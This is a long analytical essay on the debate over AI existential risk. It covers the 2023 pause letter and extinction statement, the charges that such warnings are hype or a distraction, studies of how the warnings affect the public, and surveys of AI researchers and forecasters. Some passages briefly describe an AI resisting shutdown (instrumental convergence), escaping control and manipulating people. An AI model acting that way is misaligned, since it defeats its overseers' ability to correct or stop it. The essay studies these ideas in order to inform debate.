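The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and asked whether people should let machines fill the news with propaganda, take over all the jobs and eventually replace humanity. The institute dated the letter 22 March, and the press reported it a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

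A letter that long gives people a lot to disagree with. A researcher who feared losing control of AI but thought a six-month pause useless had to either sign a demand they didn't support or stay off the list. The Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged in its FAQ that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter, so readers couldn't tell which claims a famous signatory supported. The demand also made people ask who would gain from it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while its competitors caught up. Musk had just registered his own AI company, though suspicion of self-interest on these grounds doesn't apply to the professors who signed.

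The letter also had false signatures. Someone shared it on social media before the agreed date, and the institute said some names had been "incorrectly and maliciously added" to the list. The institute improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top. But the letter relied more on its signatories than on its arguments, and a reader who heard about one false signature had no quick way to check the other thousand.

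### Laughter in the briefing room

On 30 March Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the letter at the White House. According to the White House transcript, he started with its claim that AI could "pose profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether the government would regulate it. Nobody laughed, and Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, answered seriously, pointing to principles for AI that the administration had published the previous October.

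Doocy then quoted an expert who expected that, without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. A few exchanges later she thanked him for the drama. The next reporter, who wanted to ask about an American journalist detained in Russia, apologised for moving to "a little more serious topic".

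Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* shows that the expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had not signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger, and he had called in an article for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. Doocy therefore went from citing a letter with a thousand signatures to citing a much stronger claim by a single author.

The transcript only partly supports PauseAI's view that the laughter was ridicule of the whole subject. The reporters listened to "profound risks" without laughing, and began laughing at a comic understatement that followed a sentence about everyone dying. They were also in a joking mood, because the previous question had been about whether the president would throw the first pitch of the baseball season. Doocy then asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, which happens in *The Terminator* but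 was not what the letter warned about. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* reported the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse". Still, the next reporter's apology suggests that people in the room did regard human extinction as a light topic.

Officials did take up AI after that. Boak (2023) reported in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* that Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other AI companies on 4 May. According to the White House account, the other two were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the president's chief of staff and national security adviser also attended. The administration presented its new measures as protecting people's rights and safety, which officials could discuss without inviting jokes.

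### Hinton and the single sentence

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. His research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that he left mainly to criticise Google freely. Hinton had rejected that interpretation on Twitter at the time, writing that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

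These two accounts support different kinds of trust. An employee who exposes misconduct offers inside knowledge that outsiders can't easily check, whereas Hinton was giving his opinion of a technology that other researchers could also study. Leaving made him look more honest, since nobody could say he was speaking for his employer. However, at 75 he had less to lose by giving up the job than a younger researcher would have had, and his leaving was not evidence that he was right about the danger.

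On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

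The statement had no deadline and no proposal, and it didn't explain how extinction might happen or how likely it was. People who put the chance at 1 per cent and wanted more research could sign it alongside people who put it at 50 per cent and wanted a ban. This made it easier to collect eminent names, but readers could learn less from each one. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also helped the warning sound less absurd, because governments already employ people to work on both risks.

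Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some leaders in the field. He thought many AI researchers were worried in private, while even their colleagues believed that only a handful were. If so, the statement did part of what Yudkowsky had wanted from a fire alarm, by showing worried researchers that others were worried too. It couldn't show how many people had read it and declined to sign, so it is a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed.

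Jean-Pierre was asked about extinction again, and this time she gave a sober answer, without a joke. According to the newsletter item *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (2023), she wouldn't say whether the president shared the signatories' belief, but she called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said the administration took reducing its risks seriously. The signatures may have contributed to the change in tone, though she had also had two months to prepare.

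The Future of Life Institute later issued a brief call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed it.

### "Doomsaying is great marketing"

Some critics thought the executives who signed were advertising. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science that the May statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark that saying a product could end human existence is an effective way of telling people that it is powerful, and that a business convinced of that power would be afraid to do without the product. He also thought discussing a hypothetical catastrophe cost companies much less than fixing biased software or compensating people who lost their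 jobs. He predicted that a campaign against extinction would lead to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories.

Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere. His argument was about who benefits, and it explains why a chief executive might sign better than it explains why Hinton would, since Hinton had just left the company whose product he would have been promoting. Even if Altman signed to impress investors, his motive, like the astronomers' wish for telescopes, wouldn't settle whether the warning was true.

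### Finite attention

The other main criticism was that talk of extinction distracted people from harm that AI was already doing. Some experts had made this complaint before either text appeared, in interviews published in 2022 in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, but it became much more prominent after the pause letter. DAIR founder Timnit Gebru, linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the letter within days. They had a particular reason to object, because the letter cited one of their papers to support its opening claim.

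In their reply, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Their objection was partly about responsibility. A company that builds a machine that escapes can appear to be one of its potential victims, whereas a company that underpays the people who label its data is plainly at fault. In June, a *Nature* editorial took a similar position, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

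The fullest version of the distraction charge came in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues. Three of the four were at universities in Montreal, and one was a vice president at Google. They objected to calling extinction by AI a "global priority", though they did not claim it was impossible and wanted some research on it to continue. Governments pass only so many laws in a year, funders have limited budgets, and people copy one another in deciding what to pay attention to. The four feared that prioritizing extinction would draw laws, money and attention away from surveillance, disinformation or the effect of AI on workers.

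They also argued that work on present harms, such as teaching people to resist manipulation by AI systems, would give some protection against a manipulative superintelligence. But rules written for superintelligence might do little about present harms, or make them worse. For instance, a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would make the industry less transparent and help the largest companies keep out competitors.

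Richards and colleagues compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which they considered possible but too unlikely to justify taking large sums from other problems. The comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because governments did pay for an asteroid survey, which cost little and removed most of the uncertainty. An equally cheap first step on AI would have taken little money from other work. Richards and colleagues accepted research of that kind, so their objection was to a much larger effort.

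Whether a larger effort is justified depends on the odds. Richards and colleagues likened the case for it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is, but the signatories' case didn't require an infinite loss. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would put AI among the world's most serious problems. With a chance of one in a billion, the expected number is eight. Richards and colleagues thought extinction by AI extremely unlikely, partly because a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips. Attention to the risk was mostly wasted if they were right, but overdue if Hinton was. Showing that the warnings distract people wouldn't tell us who was right, because a distracting warning may also be true.

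### Four effects and a missing link

Swoboda and colleagues turned the complaint into a formal argument so that they could test each part. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
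- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion that talk of existential risk is a distraction follows from the two premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute both. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that it also led more people to worry. They note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, gained influence over policy by playing down risks. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one risk might not reduce attention to others, since someone drawn in by a warning about extinction may go on to read about biased hiring software. They conclude that the charge of distraction is largely unsupported,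 though they allow that some trade-offs may exist.

Swoboda and colleagues are persuasive about causes. Critics had mostly seen two things happen together, such as an investment boom and a wave of warnings, and assumed that one caused the other. But the paper leaves out the simplest version of the complaint, which doesn't depend on any of the four effects. Richards and colleagues argued directly from limited time and money, and an official with one free afternoon can spend it on only one subject, whoever chose the subject and whatever investors do. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. Readers who discount Altman's warning because of his job should discount the paper in the same way, though Uuk's job doesn't invalidate its reasoning.

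### What the warnings did to readers

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make such dangers better known, made an early attempt to measure how warnings about them affect the public. In a 2023 paper, Alexia Georgiadis reported ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants ranked events that might cause human extinction in the next century and estimated how likely AI was to do so. They then read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and answered again. The average estimate for AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Awareness, as measured by the rankings, rose in 40 per cent of participants on average.

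All the participants saw a warning, so there was no control group. Some may have raised their estimates because they had just been asked about AI twice, or because they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The counting method made this worse, because Georgiadis counted anyone who ranked AI higher the second time as more aware, and grouped those who ranked it lower with those who hadn't changed. If a video had no effect but 40 per cent of viewers changed their answers at random, half of them upwards, this method would count 20 per cent of the audience as more aware.

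The average percentages are more informative, because falls cancel out rises, but there is still nothing to compare them with. The surveys ended straight after the article or video, so they can't show whether the worry lasted. With 50 people per item, they are also a weak guide to which messengers work best. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seems to have done especially well, but the reason could be his fame, another speaker in the clip or chance.

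*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for distraction directly, with a control group and a much larger sample. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and the control group saw none. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

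Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating.

| Rating in Hoes and Gilardi | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
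| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance, and without the correction, three or four would be expected to appear true by chance even if none were.

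The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, although the effect was weaker when the third experiment repeated the question on a ten-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

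The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed the threshold, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Based on the published figures, the true effect in the third experiment was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. A large distracting effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

The experiments still don't quite test what the critics claimed. Participants could give every danger a high rating, whereas Richards and colleagues were talking about choices in which one subject takes the place of another. Reading five headlines in a few minutes is also very different from following months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says fairly cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"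 come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### Ministers, editors and funders

The people who set agendas are the ones whose attention is limited. A minister may get one AI bill through parliament, and a newspaper has one front page. If a foundation moved its grants towards work on superintelligence, a survey would not detect the change, because the public could stay just as worried about biased software.

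The evidence on legislators is thin but goes mostly against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter calling for three US policies, which were meant to address both present and future harms, according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

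Members of the British House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They didn't rule out catastrophe, but gave priority to dangers such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. This shows that the warnings had not set everyone's priorities, though these members may also have thought the distraction was real and been trying to correct it.

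None of these examples shows what would have happened without the warnings. Newsom might have signed more bills on present harms, or fewer, if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money, but their funding might have grown faster without the warnings. A better test would be to follow individual foundations, newsrooms and parliamentary committees from before March 2023, and check whether those that took up extinction cut back their work on present harms more than similar ones that didn't. Even this comparison would leave some doubt about the cause, because researchers can't randomly assign warnings to institutions the way Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines to readers.

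## Surveys of AI researchers: what expertise does to worry

Surveys can give a better idea than the 2023 signatures of how many AI researchers fear extinction. They would be most useful to people who can't judge the technical argument and want to rely on expert opinion about AI, as most people do about bridges and vaccines.

### Which experts?

In this debate, "expert" can mean several kinds of people. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, but most have never worked on what far more capable systems might do. AI safety specialists do work on that, though few people who thought the danger imaginary would have chosen the job. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on questions that are settled within a year or two. Company insiders see new systems before anyone else.

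Estimates of the danger from AI differ widely. In a 2023 survey, the median machine-learning author gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger's estimate covered ten years and the superforecasters' nearly eighty, so his would have been lower if they had agreed about the danger, but it was more than 25 times as high. His four more years of evidence can hardly explain the whole gap.

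People with similar training disagree as well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. University researchers were more sceptical than those at the leading companies that AI could explosively speed up its own development. Still, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

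### From 5 per cent to 10

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, which has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third round, held in October 2023, when the group invited about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, or roughly one in seven. Among the 1,321 people who were asked the most general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

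AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and 2,052 answered (10 per cent). After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

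These researchers disagreed on what to do. Asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Far more, 72 per cent, wanted more research on AI safety. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish a trend.

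### "What worries you most about AI?"

A team at University College London (UCL) put that question to more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries and let them reply in their own words. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the replies by hand, found that only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Karanam concluded that researchers' concerns are far more varied and immediate than headlines about extinction suggest. She doesn't give a response rate.

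The categories make existential worry look a little rarer than it was. Karanam counted existential risk separately from alignment and control (4 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and disempowerment (1 per cent). The four add up to about 10 per cent, which is still a small minority and may overstate the total, since one reply could fall under several headings.

As Portfolio points out, the UCL result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, since researchers, like the public, can be concerned about a risk that isn't foremost in their minds. Concern also varied by risk within the AI Impacts survey, where 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

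Still, it is odd for a person to put a 10 per cent chance on the end of humanity and worry more about deepfakes. Some respondents may think the danger is distant. Others had perhaps never estimated its probability before the survey and would not have raised the subject themselves. Nobody at UCL asked for a probability, and the AI Impacts figures don't show how often anyone thinks about the danger, but together the two surveys suggest that many researchers do not hold the worry firmly.

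Specialists in AI risk don't agree on what to fear most either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from a list of 24 risks. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was in the top three of only 26.8 per cent of them.

### Calmer than the public

Experts worry much less about AI in general than the public does. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Only 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 per cent of the experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and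 Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short descriptions of what AI might do, and the experts again saw lower risks and greater benefits.

Experts may worry less because they know the technology too well to be easily frightened by rumours about it. But people also tend to choose careers in technologies they like, and to like technologies they earn a living from. In Pew's survey, 76 per cent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. The difference in worry also varies by subject. Experts worried far less than the public about lost jobs (25 against 56 per cent), but slightly more about AI giving people inaccurate information (70 against 66 per cent), a failure they see in their own work.

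These findings don't directly measure worry about extinction. Pew's comparison was about daily life, and a researcher can be optimistic about AI in medical diagnosis but pessimistic about superintelligence. An outsider asking whether experts are "worried about AI" has to specify which worry they mean.

### A tournament without agreement

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that tested whether the groups disagree only because they have never heard one another's reasons. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over several months they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations.

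The Irish Times reports that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century at 2.1 per cent, and the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38 per cent. The AI specialists put these chances at 12 and 3 per cent. After months of arguing with each other, both sides mostly kept their own views, and the specialists' estimates were still about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

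The superforecasters' record is a weak reason to side with them, because it includes few questions about new technology and none about extinction. They also did badly on one tournament question that has since been resolved, which was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They gave this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were far too sceptical, the superforecasters more so, but one wrong forecast about mathematics is little guide to how well either group can forecast human extinction.

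Superforecasters still think AI will probably cause serious harm. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median expert 62 per cent. If the tournament is still a guide, the two groups disagree mainly about whether such harm could grow until it killed everyone.

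### Do the calm know less?

Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, tried to explain the disagreement among AI experts by measuring what they had read. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded. His 111 participants included doctoral students and some of his own contacts. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey.

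Field asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were these:

| Term tested by Field | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
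| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(Field's abstract reports that only 21 per cent had "heard of" instrumental convergence. In fact 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.)

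He also asked for opinions on nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. Some participants saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that might escape control. The participants who knew the safety terms least were the most likely to see AI as a tool. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

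Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. For example, researchers may think an off switch is a complete answer if they have never met the argument about instrumental convergence, which explains why a system might try to prevent the switch from being used. Two results fit this reading. Although 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, despite some tension between them that people who had thought hard about the question might have noticed.

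The same pattern would appear if worry came first. Researchers who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than those who find it silly. People who know a lot about astrology are more likely than average to believe in it, and people who know a lot about viruses may well worry more about pandemics. In both cases knowledge is correlated with belief, but only the knowledge about viruses is a good reason for the belief. A correlation between vocabulary and worry can't show which case AI resembles.

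The choice of terms makes this harder to settle. Coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase, and someone who recognises it has probably read him or his admirers, so knowing it is as much a sign of belonging to a particular circle as of understanding. A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although 63 per cent of Field's participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many people also don't know specialised terms from their own field. Empirical risk minimisation is a basic idea in machine learning theory, and 43 per cent of participants had at most heard of it.

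The link is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion (0.23²). The 15 per cent who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were three or four people. Safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried enough about the risks to work on them, must have produced some of the pattern by themselves. Field's averages for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

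An experiment within the survey could have distinguished between the two readings. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a piece by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's essay that had made grey goo famous, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that did not cover the subject. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the first three should have raised concern more than the last. Participants became slightly more concerned overall, but the change was too small to show that the texts had caused it. This counts a little against the first reading, but only 87 people got past this stage, and five minutes with an extract can't replace months of study. A fairer test would be to pay randomly chosen sceptics to take a proper course on the arguments and the replies to them, then question them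 again a year later.

### How the question shapes the answer

Some researchers object to asking for these probabilities at all. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said he declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading it because he thought many of its questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

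Dietterich's point about assumptions doesn't apply to the best-known figure, because the general question was about future advances in AI and didn't assume any particular machine. Van Erven's point does apply, since someone who answers "5 per cent" to a question with no mechanism may be thinking of rogue software, engineered viruses or a war between states. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group has asked about extinction in four ways and got similar medians. But in 2023 the median was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and 10 per cent when the question gave the cause as people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different respondents answered the two versions, and naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

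Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of progress. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the answers were 56 years apart, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why. The gap is a reason to distrust small changes in any of these numbers, though it doesn't show whether the forecasts are too early or too late.

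Grace defended the survey by arguing that it is important to know whether most researchers consider extinction a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That seems a good reason to ask, but it doesn't resolve Dietterich's broader complaint. He doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before they answer, and nobody asks them to show one.

### Who answers

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey didn't respond. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics specialist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation to the previous one because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that such surveys over-represent junior people and those keen to express an opinion. She also noted that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose members tend to emphasise present harms.

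A self-selected group can hold very unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an evening on existential risk are already worried.

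If researchers who would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance were twice as likely as others to respond in 2024, their 51 per cent of the responses would correspond to about 34 per cent of everyone invited. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be about 68 per cent. For the true share to be only 5 per cent, they would have to have been about 20 times as likely to respond. Non-response therefore makes the exact share very uncertain, but the bias would have to be extreme for the worried researchers to be a small minority.

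The bias may not run towards alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably had too few staff from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. After the 2023 survey, Grace's team compared response rates across groups and found them similar for most. This is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but the check could not show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond than unworried ones of the same age and rank.

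Survey averages leave out people who refuse to give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at between 60 and 80 per cent, while others called it low. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a further group said far too little is known to make an estimate, which may be the most defensible answer.

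### One set of answers, two stories

When estimates run from near 0 to 99 per cent, the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose nine researchers give these chances of catastrophe, in per cent: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80. The median, or middle answer, is 5 and the mean is 16.2, the same figures that AI Impacts reported for 2023. From these nine answers, one journalist could accurately report that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe very unlikely, and another that researchers on average put it at about one in six, the odds in Russian roulette.

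More than half of that mean comes from the one person who said 80. If she changed her answer to 20, the mean would fall to 9.6 and the median wouldn't change. The median is less affected by a few people who exaggerate or misread the question, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried people are. The mean is the better choice for a reader who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to have the right number, and the median for one who suspects that the extreme answers were careless.

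The median can also jump when little has changed. Suppose the researchers who said 2 and 3 per cent both move to 10. The median doubles from 5 to 10, while the mean rises only from 16.2 to 17.9. In the published results for 2024, the median similarly doubled while the mean rose by about two points. People like round numbers, so many answers cluster at 5 and 10, and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The headline "Researchers' fear of extinction doubles in a year" would exaggerate such a change.

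### What deference can deliver

Trusting experts works best when they regularly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI experts have had no such practice with machines that surpass people. There is therefore no record to judge their estimates by. Their knowledge of present systems is more helpful on the separate steps of the argument for AI risk, such as whether training reliably produces the goals that engineers intended. But few of them have studied every step, and most of the survey questions are about the conclusion.

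The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, writes that the predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" and therefore reveal little about the world. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with cluelessness. Cluelessness also isn't a reason for calm, just as an engineer who had no idea whether a bridge would hold wouldn't open it to traffic.

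Two conclusions from the surveys don't depend on trusting any single number. A large share of the researchers who answer give the danger a substantial chance, so it isn't only cranks, film fans and company publicists who take it seriously. AI researchers as a group, however, do not expect everyone to die. The estimated probability depends on who is counted as an expert, and can range from well under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

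Some decisions hardly depend on which group is right. By the rough calculation used above for the distraction debate, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify a good deal of research. Stopping the development of advanced AI would cost far more, and whether the risk justifies that does depend heavily on which group is right. Anyone who wants to decide will have to look at the experts' reasons, because counting experts won't settle the question.

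## The effective altruist and rationalist communities as messengers

Many of the people who warn the public about AI risk learned the argument in two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, whose members often share donors, employers and houses. They did not reach their views independently, although polls of AI researchers count each answer as if the respondent had. Some critics think a listener can judge the warning by looking at these communities, without studying the argument.

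### A field outside the universities

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, when hardly any academics studied the dangers of AI. His later essays on clear thinking attracted many of the readers who became the rationalists. This community, based online and in the Bay Area, is devoted to better reasoning, and its main forum is LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit his writing, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field.

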